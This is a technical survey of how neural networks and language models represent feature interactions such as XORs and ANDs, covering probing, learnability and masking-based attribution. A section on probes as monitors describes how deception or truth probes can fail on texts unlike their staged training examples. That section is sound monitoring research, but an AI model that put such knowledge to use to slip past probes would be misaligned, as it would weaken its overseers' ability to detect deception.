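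Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues explain that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant features than for the others, so the weights on the relevant features grow steadily throughout the plateau, before accuracy visibly improves. A random search would not explain the results, because it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

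Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give the size of this signal. For a parity of r features, the initial gradient is of order N^(−(r−1)/2) on the relevant weights and smaller by a factor of N on the others. It shrinks as r grows for the same reason that high-order interactions are faint in a random layer. With one new example per step, they expect learning to take about N^(r−1) steps when r ≥ 2, apart from logarithmic factors. The table applies both results to N = 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

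| Order r | Candidate parities | Target-dependent part of the gradient, relative to G | Steps to learn one parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | at most 1/707 | 10^3 |
| 3 | about 1.7 × 10^8 | at most 1/13,000 | 10^6 |
| 4 | about 4.1 × 10^10 | at most 1/204,000 | 10^9 |
| 5 | about 8.3 × 10^12 | at most 1/2,900,000 | 10^12 |

### When lower orders lead to higher ones

High-order interactions are much easier to learn if the target also contains lower-order ones that lead up to them. Abbe and colleagues compare two functions of four features out of N, each written as +1 or −1:

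z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone.

The first function takes about N steps to learn and the second about N³. In the first, the gradient immediately shows that z₁ matters. Once the neurons have a large weight on z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives a signal about z₂ nearly as strong as if z₂ were a term on its own. The network then finds z₃ and z₄ in the same way. A function whose variables can be found one after another like this is called a staircase.

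A function's leap measures how far it is from a staircase. It is the largest number of new features that any parity term adds when the terms are ordered to introduce features as gradually as possible. The leap is 1 for the first function and 4 for the second. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows as N^(leap−1), or as N if the leap is 1. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. In an experiment with 100 features, they used parities of 1, 5, 9 and 14 features, each containing the one before. The network learned them in that order, with a plateau before each new term.

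An AND of r features contains the parity of every subset of those features, so its leap is 1. By this measure, gradient descent should find the features of an AND far more easily than those of an XOR of the same order. But the signal weakens as r grows, because each parity has a coefficient of size 1/2^r. The conjecture also has exceptions for special combinations of coefficients, and the equal coefficients of an AND might be such a combination.

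The difficulty of XORs also depends on features being true half the time. If each feature is true on one text in ten, independently of the others, a three-way XOR has a correlation of 0.45 with each of its features, so the gradient points to the right features from the start. For a ten-way XOR, the correlation is still 0.08. Barak and colleagues cite several results in which networks learn parities efficiently on inputs that are not uniform. But this correlation also lets the network reduce its loss without computing the interaction. A weighted sum of the features explains about 60% of the variance of the three-way XOR, and the inputs where it fails are uncommon.

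Feedback on the parts of an interaction can also help a network learn it. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the target was the parity of the slopes. Networks that were also given the slope of each line as a label learned much faster than networks given only the parity, which made no visible progress when each input contained many images. Predicting text often rewards the parts of an interaction separately, and such interactions should be easier to find than the worst case suggests.

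These results make it unlikely that training would select for the XORs of every order in Marks's counting argument. Each XOR would have to improve predictions by itself, and most high-order ones would produce almost no gradient signal. Training can still learn pairwise interactions, ANDs of a few features, and XORs that build on useful lower-order ones.

### Experiments that would settle the question

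The three views of what networks do lead to different predictions about training, which researchers could test in small networks. A suitable task would have known, sparse basic features stored in overlapping directions, and a known list of useful interactions that includes ANDs and XORs of several orders. Researchers could then compare the interactions on the list with those that are not useful for any output, both in the trained network and in a copy with a frozen random first layer.

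If networks store interactions because they are useful, the useful ones should become stronger than in the random copy and stay readable across several layers. If interactions are mostly by-products, the useless ones should remain about as strong as in the random copy and weaken as their order increases. If networks keep the parts and combine them when needed, a useful interaction should appear just before the layer that uses it, and earlier layers should carry little more than the basic features. A network might do all three for different interactions, so the list should include interactions of different orders and degrees of usefulness.

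Changing the loss has already reversed the result of one experiment, so the comparison has to cover squared error, higher powers and cross-entropy, as well as networks with attention and with several layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether neuron sharing persists in deeper networks, and whether those networks develop anything like the error-correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues. For each setting, researchers should calculate how well the best network without shared neurons could do, and whether a network with shared neurons could do better under that loss.

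Finally, interventions have to show that the outputs depend on the interactions. Swapping the codes of two ANDs should swap the outputs that depend on them, and removing one AND should damage only the outputs that depend on it, while leaving the features it combines intact. The same interventions should be run on the random copy, because if they succeed there too, they cannot distinguish a circuit that training built from one that was available by chance.

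## Which interactions can be read from language models

For the toy networks, researchers chose the basic features and knew which interactions the task rewarded. Nobody has a list of either for a language model. The usual approach is to pick a few features, write texts in which they vary independently, and fit a linear probe for each combination. Marks did this in January 2024, and much of the later discussion of XORs in language models starts from his results.

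### Alice, Bob and the city of Calgary

Marks used about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some of them false, and about 1,500 negated versions such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text therefore had three features: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B and took the layer 14 activation vector at the final full stop. He then fitted probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%.

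The probes classified XORs of two features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The most surprising case was "Alice" XOR "not", which seems useless for predicting text. Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end of the statements, and when he replaced the statements with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

The probing results that Marks discussed are all for XORs of two features, and he and Shah afterwards treated the three-way XOR as an open question. His data bear on it indirectly, because the three features are not equally basic. Let m be "the city is in the named country". A statement without "not" is true when m is true, and a statement with "not" is true when m is false, so

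true = m XOR "not", and "not" XOR true = m.

One of the XORs that Marks's probes read is therefore just m, which the model needs to determine whether the statement is true. Another, "Alice" XOR true, equals "Alice" XOR "not" XOR m. It has order two if truth is treated as a basic feature and order three if m is. The model may well compute truth first and then combine it with "Alice", so a probe's success in reading this XOR is not evidence that the model computes three-way XORs in general.

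### Controls and follow-ups

As on the square, a probe can reach 75% accuracy on an XOR without any interaction, here by reading "Alice" OR "not". Marks's centring test lowers this baseline to 50%. He subtracted the average activation vector of the negated texts from the vector of each negated text, and did the same for the other texts. If the model represented the two features as a plain sum, this would remove every trace of "not", and texts with the same name would have the same vector whether or not they were negated. An XOR probe would then get 50%. But the probes still read "Alice" XOR "not" and "not" XOR true with good accuracy, so the activations contain an interaction.

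Marks also tested whether a large network produces such interactions automatically. He shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the distribution of weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, but they were at most 75% accurate on the XOR.

This seems to conflict with the finding that random layers make pairwise interactions readable. A likely explanation is that the statements also differ in their cities and countries, so "Alice" and "not" are only two of many varying features, and in a random layer each pair's interaction gets fainter as the number of features grows. A toy experiment by Fabien Roger, another reader of the post, fits this explanation. He passed random lists of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Probes could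 not read XORs of individual entries unless each list consisted of many copies of a shorter list.

By the earlier formula for one random layer, a pair of features has about 0.64/N of the variance of a single feature, where N is the number of different features. Copying a feature gives it more input weights but doesn't increase N. A pair has less than a thousandth of a single feature's variance when there are 1,000 different features, but about 6% when there are ten, each copied 100 times. Roger noted that features in transformers are often redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough.

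Marks gave the most weight to an explanation that relies on trained computation. A model might compute many useful features that each depend slightly on the combination of "Alice" and "not", and a probe could add them up. If each feature carries an interaction a tenth as large as its noise, and the noise is independent across features, a probe needs about 540 of them to reach 99% accuracy. Marks still thought it would be surprising for so many features to depend on an arbitrary pair in this way.

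The results outside LLaMA-2-13B are weaker. Readers who tested Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, found that XOR probes beat 75% accuracy, which is possible without any interaction, only at the last layer and at one point in training, step 16,000. Another reader tested a different model, combining "Alice" or "Bob" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the two features exceeded 90%, but the XOR probe got at most 75%. The reader reported low confidence in this result.

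Some of Marks's probes scored well below 50%. This can happen with a small, balanced dataset because the training and test texts are not independent. Suppose five of ten statements about India are true. If all five true ones and three of the false ones end up in the training set, the two left for testing are both false, so a probe that has learned "India means true" gets both wrong. Marks ran another experiment with 10,000 texts, mainly to check that this problem disappears with more data. The problem affects features the probe can't read, so it doesn't undermine the near-perfect results.

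### What eight averages can show

Three binary features divide the texts into eight groups, each with an average activation vector. If a probe can separate these averages according to some function of the features, how much has the network done to make that possible? A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the baseline. It counts the ways in which a flat boundary can divide n points in d dimensions into two labelled classes:

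2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)].

The points must be in general position, meaning that no more of them lie on a common line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface than is unavoidable. Four such points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the number found earlier for the corners of a square. When n is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^n, so every division works. In this case, general position means that the points are affinely independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1.

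A flat boundary can divide eight points in all 256 ways, including by the three-way XOR, if the points span seven dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so the eight averages will span seven unless they satisfy some exact relation. They would satisfy such relations if they were exact sums of features, because they would then form a cube (possibly a slanted one) in three dimensions. But even tiny deviations from the cube make all 256 divisions possible if they span four further independent directions. Errors in estimating the averages from a limited number of texts would produce such deviations even if the true averages formed a perfect cube.

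The same theorem shows why a probe's accuracy on its training texts is uninformative here. Marks fitted his probes on about 2,400 texts in 5,120 dimensions. If those texts are in general position, then for any labelling of them, even one chosen by coin flips, there is a probe that fits it without error. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) therefore assigns each word a random label, trains an identical control probe on those labels, and subtracts the control's accuracy from the real probe's.

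A probe can read an interaction accurately on new texts only if the interaction is large compared with the variation within each group. If the XOR moves the activations by e in either direction along the probe's axis, and other variation has a standard deviation of σ, accuracy is Φ(e/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 99% accuracy, e must be about 2.3σ. The interaction was large enough in Marks's trained model but not in his shuffled one, so learned weights must have contributed.

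But this is weak evidence of how much capacity the model has set aside. Making every function of three features readable takes seven dimensions, four more than the features alone. An experiment that varies three features can't reveal more than those seven, so it can't test whether a model contains [2^N interactions](#). One reader suggested the model might compute XORs only among its most salient features, perhaps the top 50. These form 1,225 pairs, few enough for each to have its own dimension in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks doubted that the truth of a statement about a city would be among those top features.

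### A probe on four corners of a cube

Marks also argued that if XORs were as salient as basic features, linear probes would fail whenever an unrelated feature changed. With a XOR b as a third coordinate, the four kinds of text are again at (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0). If a researcher trains a probe for a only on texts where b is false, the training texts lie at (0,0,0) and (1,0,1), so the probe points along (1,0,1). It gives these texts a score of 0 when a is false and 2 when a is true, with a cut-off at 1.

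When b becomes true, the text without a is at (0,1,1) and scores 0 + 1 = 1. The text with a is at (1,1,0) and also scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the probe can't distinguish them. This failure only requires b to stay the same in the training texts, not to correlate with a.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let P be the standard deviation of the activations along a's direction and E the standard deviation along the XOR's direction, and suppose these directions are perpendicular. Switching a from false to true moves the activations by an amount proportional to (P, E) when b is false and to (P, −E) when b is true. The cosine of the angle between these two movements is

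α = (P² − E²)/(P² + E²).

Suppose the case is symmetric and the noise is normally distributed. If a probe is right with probability Φ(z) on texts like its training texts, it is right with probability Φ(αz) after b changes. The table applies this formula to a probe that is initially right 99% of the time.

| Salience of the XOR relative to a (E/P) | Cosine α | Accuracy after b changes |
|---|---|---|
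| 0.1 | 0.98 | 98.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 74% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.60 | 8% |

Probes often transfer, which suggests that most XORs are much less salient than the features they combine. Marks found that a truth probe fitted on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements. He also ranked the directions in his data by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" was mainly on the first direction and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward.

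His truth probe transferred much less well from plain statements to negated ones. We would expect this even if the model represented no useless XORs. Truth and m are identical in plain statements, so the probe picks up both, but m is the opposite of truth in negated statements. For the same reason, good transfer in one direction doesn't show that a probe will transfer in others.

Results were also mixed in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained probes on pairs of contrasting prompts built from two question sets and tested them on short factual questions. Average accuracy was 81% for the Qwen models but only 54% for Llama-4-Scout. The test prompts used the same framing templates as the training prompts, so some of the successful probes may have responded to the templates' wording.

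The top rows of the table match Shah's explanation, described earlier, that a probe can give a weak XOR some weight and still classify texts correctly. He also considered that the probe might ignore a weak XOR entirely, but doubted it. The geometry supports his doubt, because with equal noise in all directions, a probe that points from one average to the other weights the two directions in the ratio P to E.

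Shah also said this kind of failure was not new. For example, agents trained in a game where monsters are almost always present can keep collecting shields after the monsters are gone. Marks answered that such an agent confuses two ordinary features, shields and a high score, that were correlated in training, whereas an XOR can mislead a probe even when the basic features are uncorrelated. Shah thought the distinction was less sharp, since a and a XOR b are correlated when b is fixed.

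Both of them considered a single unrelated feature. If m unrelated features are fixed in training and all of them change at once, each contributes its own XOR with a, and the cosine becomes

(P² − mE²)/(P² + mE²).

With m = 100 and each XOR a tenth as salient as a, the cosine is 0 if all hundred features change, and the probe does no better than chance. If only ten change, the cosine is 0.9 and accuracy falls from 99% to about 98%. So weak XORs do little harm when test texts resemble the training texts in most ways, but together they could make a probe useless when the texts are very different.

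### Two measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already developed measures for this situation. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of task variables, for instance to a particular picture only under a particular rule. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) showed how nonlinear mixing makes brain activity span more dimensions across the conditions of a task, which allows linear readouts to make more distinctions. Shi and colleagues point out that this proposed benefit concerns dimensions across conditions, which are separate from the number of features that a code of fixed width can store.

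Shattering dimensionality measures how many distinctions are readable. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. We fit a linear probe to each split and average the accuracies. The name refers to "shattering" a set of points, which means being able to divide it in every possible way.

This average can be high even without interactions. Suppose the eight conditions are at the corners of a cube. The best flat boundary for each split gets every corner right in seven of the 35 splits and one corner wrong in another 24. It gets two corners wrong in the remaining four splits, which are the three pairwise XORs and the three-way XOR. The average accuracy is 89%, so a researcher looking for interactions should report the accuracy for the four XORs separately.

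Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures whether a probe still works under conditions it was not fitted on. To compute it, we hold out one condition on each side of a split, fit the probe on the others, and test it on the two held-out conditions. We then average the results over all choices of held-out conditions. A related measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions in which a feature moves the activations under different conditions. *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi et al., 2020) introduced both measures. With two features, the parallelism score is usually the cosine α in the formula above.

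When there is little noise and the averages of eight conditions form an exact cube, the CCGP of each basic feature is 100%, but shattering dimensionality is at most 89%. If the eight averages are instead equally far from one another, shattering dimensionality is 100% but CCGP is at chance, because what a probe learns about some conditions doesn't help with the others. A slightly distorted cube can score nearly 100% on both measures, as long as the distortions are larger than the noise but much smaller than the cube. This would explain how Marks could read XORs so accurately from a model in which probes for basic features still transferred.

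Parallelism also distinguishes basic features from XORs when decoding accuracy doesn't. If we hold b fixed and switch the XOR from false to true, the activations move by an amount proportional to (P, E) for one value of b and (−P, E) for the other. The cosine between these movements is −α. So if the direction of a is nearly the same for both values of b, the direction of the XOR nearly reverses when b changes, even though probes fitted on all the texts may decode both features perfectly.

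### Interactions in recent models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied these measures to 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models saw one of four nonsense words, chose "left" or "right", and were told whether the choice was correct. Occasionally a hidden context changed, reversing the correct answer for all four words. A model that inferred the change from one mistake could answer correctly for the other three words the first time it saw them in the new context.

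This task requires an XOR. In the first context, the correct answer is "left" for one group of words and "right" for a second group. Across both contexts, the correct answer is "right" if the word is in the second group or the context is the second one, but not both, and "left" otherwise.

Zeng and Wang compared sessions in which the models made this inference with sessions in which they did not. The table gives averages over the six possible pairs of words.

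| | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the word | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| CCGP of the word across contexts | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Parallelism of the word | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Decoding the context | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| CCGP of the context across words | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Parallelism of the context | 0.407 | 0.495 |

We can use the formula for α to estimate the size of the interaction between word and context. If the directions are perpendicular, a parallelism of 0.966 means that the interaction is about 13% as salient as the difference between two words, and a parallelism of 0.495 means that the same interaction is about 58% as salient as the context. These are probably overestimates, since noise in the averages also lowers parallelism. Even so, they show that an interaction can be faint compared with one of its parts and substantial compared with the other. Calling XORs "less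 salient than basic features" omits this difference, which matters because a probe for the less salient feature of a pair is at much greater risk from the interaction than a probe for the other.

Larger models represented the context more strongly. The correct response was also easier to decode from them, but its direction was less consistent. The response is an XOR of word group and context, so we would expect this if the context's salience grew faster than the interaction's.

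Zeng and Wang then trained the models to make each feature's direction more parallel across conditions, without training them to predict the next token. The share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16% to 43%. This training in effect penalized interactions among context, response and outcome, so the improvement suggests that large interactions can interfere with a task. However, the training objective grouped the activations by the true context, so it also gave the models information about which trials belonged together. The experiment can't separate the effects of that information and the geometry.

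Words in ordinary language also show interactions. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation of a word such as "walk" into a part that belongs to the word, a part that belongs to its grammatical class, and a part specific to "walk" as a verb. The third part is an interaction of order two. It was present in all six pretrained language models examined, and it grew from layer to layer. It also contained information about the grammatical class that the class's own part lacked.

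To find out where such interactions come from, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled the size of the interaction. Some had no interaction, so word and class contributed separately to the score of each possible next token. ReLU networks trained on these languages still formed one. In the widest networks, it made up a median of 0.56% of the measured representation and differed reliably from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Networks without a nonlinear function could not form an interaction. This is direct evidence that training produces interactions that serve no purpose, as the by-product view predicts, but the interactions were small and the experiment covered only pairs.

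Yang and colleagues offer a theory of how such interactions change during training. In a linear network with one hidden layer, let ν be the variance along the XOR divided by the variance along the basic feature, with one value for the inputs and another for the targets. After long training,

α = (1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_targets))/(1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)).

If either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, α is 1 and the feature's direction becomes exactly the same in every condition. Labels for a single feature contain no interaction, but next-token targets may, because the next token can depend on combinations of features.

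Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with ReLU or similar functions, the nonlinear function never increases the magnitude of α. If only two equally strong features vary and α is 1 before a random ReLU layer, the kernel formula given earlier implies that α falls to 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, after the layer. If ten equally strong features vary, α falls only to about 0.88.

They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with 18 groups of word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". In the layer just before the activations they measured, they replaced the nonlinear function with one that leaves its input unchanged. Directions became more consistent for all 18 groups. Probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, with an average accuracy gain of only about one percentage point. The nonlinear function in that layer therefore adds interactions that hurt transfer,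 but only slightly. The experiment changed only one layer, so it doesn't measure the interactions that earlier layers had added.

### Probes as monitors

Some researchers hope to use probes to monitor models, for example to detect when a model states something it represents as false. Such a probe has to work on texts unlike those used to fit it. If the probe is meant to detect a feature a, the safest training data vary as many other features as possible. When another feature b is true in half of the texts where a is true and half of the texts where a is false, the XOR of a and b doesn't help to predict a, and its contribution to the probe cancels. Varying many features independently and at random cancels the XORs of a with every group of those features, so no one has to list the groups.

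Marks thought controlling for arbitrary combinations in this way looked impractical. It is certainly impossible for features that researchers can't vary. For example, a probe for deception might be fitted entirely on staged examples, so "this is a staged example" is always true in training and false in use. No held-out test on staged examples would reveal the problem. A CCGP test would be more informative because it holds out whole conditions. If a probe fails whenever one kind of scenario is missing from its training data, we should not trust it in a new kind of scenario.

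Readable XORs also make it easier to mistake shallow information for understanding. Marks had long doubted the data used to test contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. One prompt format showed a film review followed by a claim that its sentiment was positive or negative. A feature such as "the review contains 'great'" XOR "the claim says 'positive'" would often indicate whether the claim was right. If a small model carried such XORs, a probe could succeed without the model having judged whether the claim was true. The problem is worse for methods without labels, because each readable XOR is another direction they might return. Shah said he would nearly always fit probes with labels instead.

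An accurate monitor may also read information that has little effect on what the model writes next. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 but never changed the most likely next token. Removing those that mattered only to the token changed that token every time and barely affected the score. Some separation is expected because they selected features that mattered to only one of the two. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the most likely next token 25% of the time.

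### Measuring interactions of order three and above

The results so far mostly concern pairs, whereas the exponential count depends on interactions of much higher order. The obvious next step is to repeat Marks's experiment with XORs of three, four and more features, but accuracy alone becomes less informative as the order rises. Suppose a model carries every interaction among r features except the r-way one. The 2^r group averages then satisfy exactly one linear relation, and a flat boundary can make every division except the r-way XOR and its negation. It can therefore match the r-way XOR on all groups but one. When the groups are equally common, the baseline is

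1 − 1/2^r,

which is 75% for two features, 87.5% for three and 93.75% for four. A probe that reads a three-way XOR with 85% accuracy is thus no evidence that the model represents it.

Extending Marks's centring test solves this problem. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits the activation vectors for prompts with three variables into an overall average, a term for each variable, a term for each pair and a three-way term. If we subtract the overall average, the single-variable terms and the pair terms from the group averages, and apply the same correction to new texts, the baseline for a three-way XOR falls to 50%.

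Researchers should also measure the size of each term, because an interaction can be too weak for a probe to detect in a single text but measurable across many. An XOR that moves the activations by a tenth of the noise in either direction gives a probe only 54% accuracy, but averaged over 10,000 texts, the movement is ten times its standard error. Houghton and colleagues avoid counting noise as an interaction by estimating each term twice, on separate halves of the data, and multiplying the estimates. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the product.

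Ten binary features divide texts into 1,024 groups and form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four. Researchers can measure all these interactions with one balanced dataset, because every parity function uses every text. If [the decay postulate](#) is right, typical amplitudes should fall by a similar factor with each added feature. Useful interactions might stand out at any order, and if the model [computes combinations speculatively](#), even arbitrary triples should be strong in early layers. Repeating the measurements on a shuffled copy would show how much of the pattern depends on training. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with alternative basic features, such as m in place of truth, because the order of an interaction depends on which features are basic.

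These measurements would still not show that the model uses any of the interactions. To test this, researchers would have to remove the three-way term from the activations, leave the lower-order terms in place, and check whether the output stops depending on the three-way combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) defines a suitable measure for the output, the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that no combination of effects up to order r can explain.

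## Which interactions affect outputs and appear in feature dictionaries

Researchers can also count interactions without probes, by masking some of the words in a text and measuring how the model's output changes. Each basic feature is then the presence of one word, and a text of N words has 2^N masked versions. Any interaction they find this way affects the output, but the method doesn't show where in the network it arises.

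### Measuring an interaction by masking

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose we mask only "never" and "fails", and a sentiment model gives these invented scores:

| Words left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

Adding "never" alone changes the score by −2, and adding "fails" alone changes it by −3. If the effects added up, the score with both words would be 1 − 2 − 3 = −4. It is 3, so the interaction contributes 7. The test used on the square gives the same number: 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 7.

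A method that credits only single words has to divide this 7 between the two words. Shapley values, a common method of this kind, divide it equally, which brings the totals to +1.5 for "never" and +0.5 for "fails". Both words then look positive, although each lowers the score by itself.

For three words, the interaction is

v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none),

where v is the output when only the listed words remain. If the output is the AND of the three words, this gives 1, and the interactions between pairs are 0. If it is their XOR, each single word has an effect of 1, each pair −2 and the triple 4, and these effects add up to the correct output of 1 when all three words are present.

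For any set of words S, the general formula adds the outputs for all subsets of S, with a minus sign for each subset that leaves out an odd number of the words in S. The result is called the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it for bargaining games. The output for any set of remaining words always equals the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, including the empty set. Because this holds for every function, an exact match between the dividends and a model's outputs would be evidence about the model only if it used just a few dividends.

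Measuring every dividend for N parts takes 2^N runs. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used 256 runs to do this for eight parts of an AI agent's input. If only interactions up to order three matter, researchers need to run only the versions that keep at most three parts. That takes 697 runs for 16 parts and 43,745 for 64, but about 167 million for 1,000. Researchers can save runs by first selecting the parts that matter most, but a selection based on each part's individual effect can miss a part that acts only through interactions.

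### Finding the large interactions with fewer runs

Kang and colleagues use parity functions instead of dividends. The dividend for a pair of words compares four outputs with all the other words masked. The pair's parity coefficient, multiplied by four, is the same comparison averaged over every way of masking the other words. With ten words and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each output, the standard deviation of the noise is 2σ for the dividend and σ/8 for the average. The two measures can also differ without noise, because "never" and "fails" may interact differently when the rest of the sentence is present.

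If only a few parity coefficients are large, Kang and colleagues can find them without trying every combination:

1. They generate masks from eight bits. Each word gets a random subset of the bits, and its mask depends on the XOR of that subset. This gives 256 masks. Many parities are indistinguishable on these masks, so the 2^N coefficients fall into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal the total of each bin.
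2. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain only one. To identify its words, they reverse the masking of a chosen group of words in all 256 runs. This changes the sign of every parity that has an odd number of words in the group. The pattern of sign changes over several groups identifies the words.
3. They repeat the procedure with two other random assignments of bits. Once they have found a coefficient, they subtract it from its bins, which may leave another large coefficient alone in one of them.

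The groups come from an error-correcting code. About 5 log₂ N groups are enough if the number of words in the interaction plus the number of misread signs is at most five. For a text of 1,000 words, the method takes 43,008 runs, while trying every mask would take about 10^301. For texts of up to 14 words, the method takes more runs than trying every mask.

The table gives some of their results. They tested DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DROP and HotpotQA, two sets of questions about passages. Fidelity is the share of the output's variance on new random masks that the coefficients they found explain. The last column gives the fidelity of the best fit with one weight per word or sentence.

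| Task and input length | Runs | Coefficients found | Fidelity | Fidelity without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 370 | 100% | 84% |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 114 | 82% | 63% |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 82 | 71% | 59% |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 77 | 58% | 29% |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 36 | 55% | 48% |
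| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 108 | 87% | 38% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 73 | 63% | 53% |

Fewer than a hundred coefficients, some of them for single words, explain most of the variance for reviews of over a thousand words. This is strong evidence that a small fraction of the possible interactions has much of the effect on the output. But between 29% and 45% of the variance is unexplained in the longest reviews and in both DROP rows, and it could come from a great many weak interactions. The method finds only interactions that stand out from everything else in their bin, so the falling number of coefficients isn't evidence that long texts involve fewer interactions.

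High-order ANDs could also go unnoticed. A random mask keeps each word half the time, so it keeps all ten words of a ten-word AND in only one run in 1,024. Even if this AND changed the output as much as a single word does, it would contribute only 1/256 as much variance. Fidelity can therefore be 99% even when a ten-word interaction has a large effect in the original, unmasked text.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs by about a factor of ten at equal fidelity. They noticed that large interactions usually come with large lower-order ones. On film reviews and captioned images, when they dropped one word or image patch from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. They therefore fit a collection of small decision trees, which find such hierarchies easily, to the model's outputs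 on random masks, and then calculated the trees' parity coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set. The trees did badly in simulations with five-word parities and no hierarchy.

The hierarchy that Butler and colleagues observe may come from a small number of ANDs. A single AND of five words already forms a perfect hierarchy, because it is spread equally over the parities of all subsets of those words. The hierarchy also resembles the staircases that gradient descent learns easily, but ANDs are a simpler explanation.

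### The claim that few interactions are salient

A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the stronger claim that a well-trained network encodes only a small number of salient interactions on any input. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) reported this pattern in networks trained for many tasks. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) called a dividend salient if its size was more than 5% of the largest, and found about 20 to 80 salient dividends per input.

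In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested language models on sentences from a question-answering dataset, choosing ten words in each. Of the 1,024 possible dividends, an average of 29 were salient in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B. If the outputs were random numbers, roughly 650 would pass the same threshold, so these models have far fewer salient interactions than an arbitrary function. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports 50 to 150 salient interactions per input, counting both ANDs and ORs.

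Ren and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of salient interactions under three conditions:

1. Interactions above some order have no effect.
2. On average, the output rises as more words remain unmasked.
3. The output doesn't collapse when words are masked. With m′ of m words left, the average output is at least (m′/m)^q times as large, for some constant q.

The proof uses the total of all dividends of order r, A_r. If we leave m random words in place, all r words of a given set remain with probability C(m,r)/C(N,r). The average output with m words left, measured from the fully masked output, is therefore the sum of A_r × C(m,r)/C(N,r) over all orders. The last two conditions make this average rise gradually, which limits the growth of the totals to roughly N^q. If every salient dividend is at least τ in size and all dividends of order r have the same sign, at most A_r/τ dividends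 of that order can be salient.

In the three language models, q was about 0.9 to 1.5. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of sentences. The other sentences had more salient interactions, averaging 43, 80 and 66 in the three models. The theorem allowed an average of 184 to 293 salient interactions, several times the number observed.

The first condition alone rules out most possible interactions. If none has an order above three, a text of 1,000 words has at most 167 million interactions instead of 10^301. Ren and colleagues argue that an AND of 100 words would be an overfitted pattern that networks rarely learn, and they show that high-order dividends are usually close to zero in the three models. This result supports the condition for these sentences, but it is an observation about trained models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

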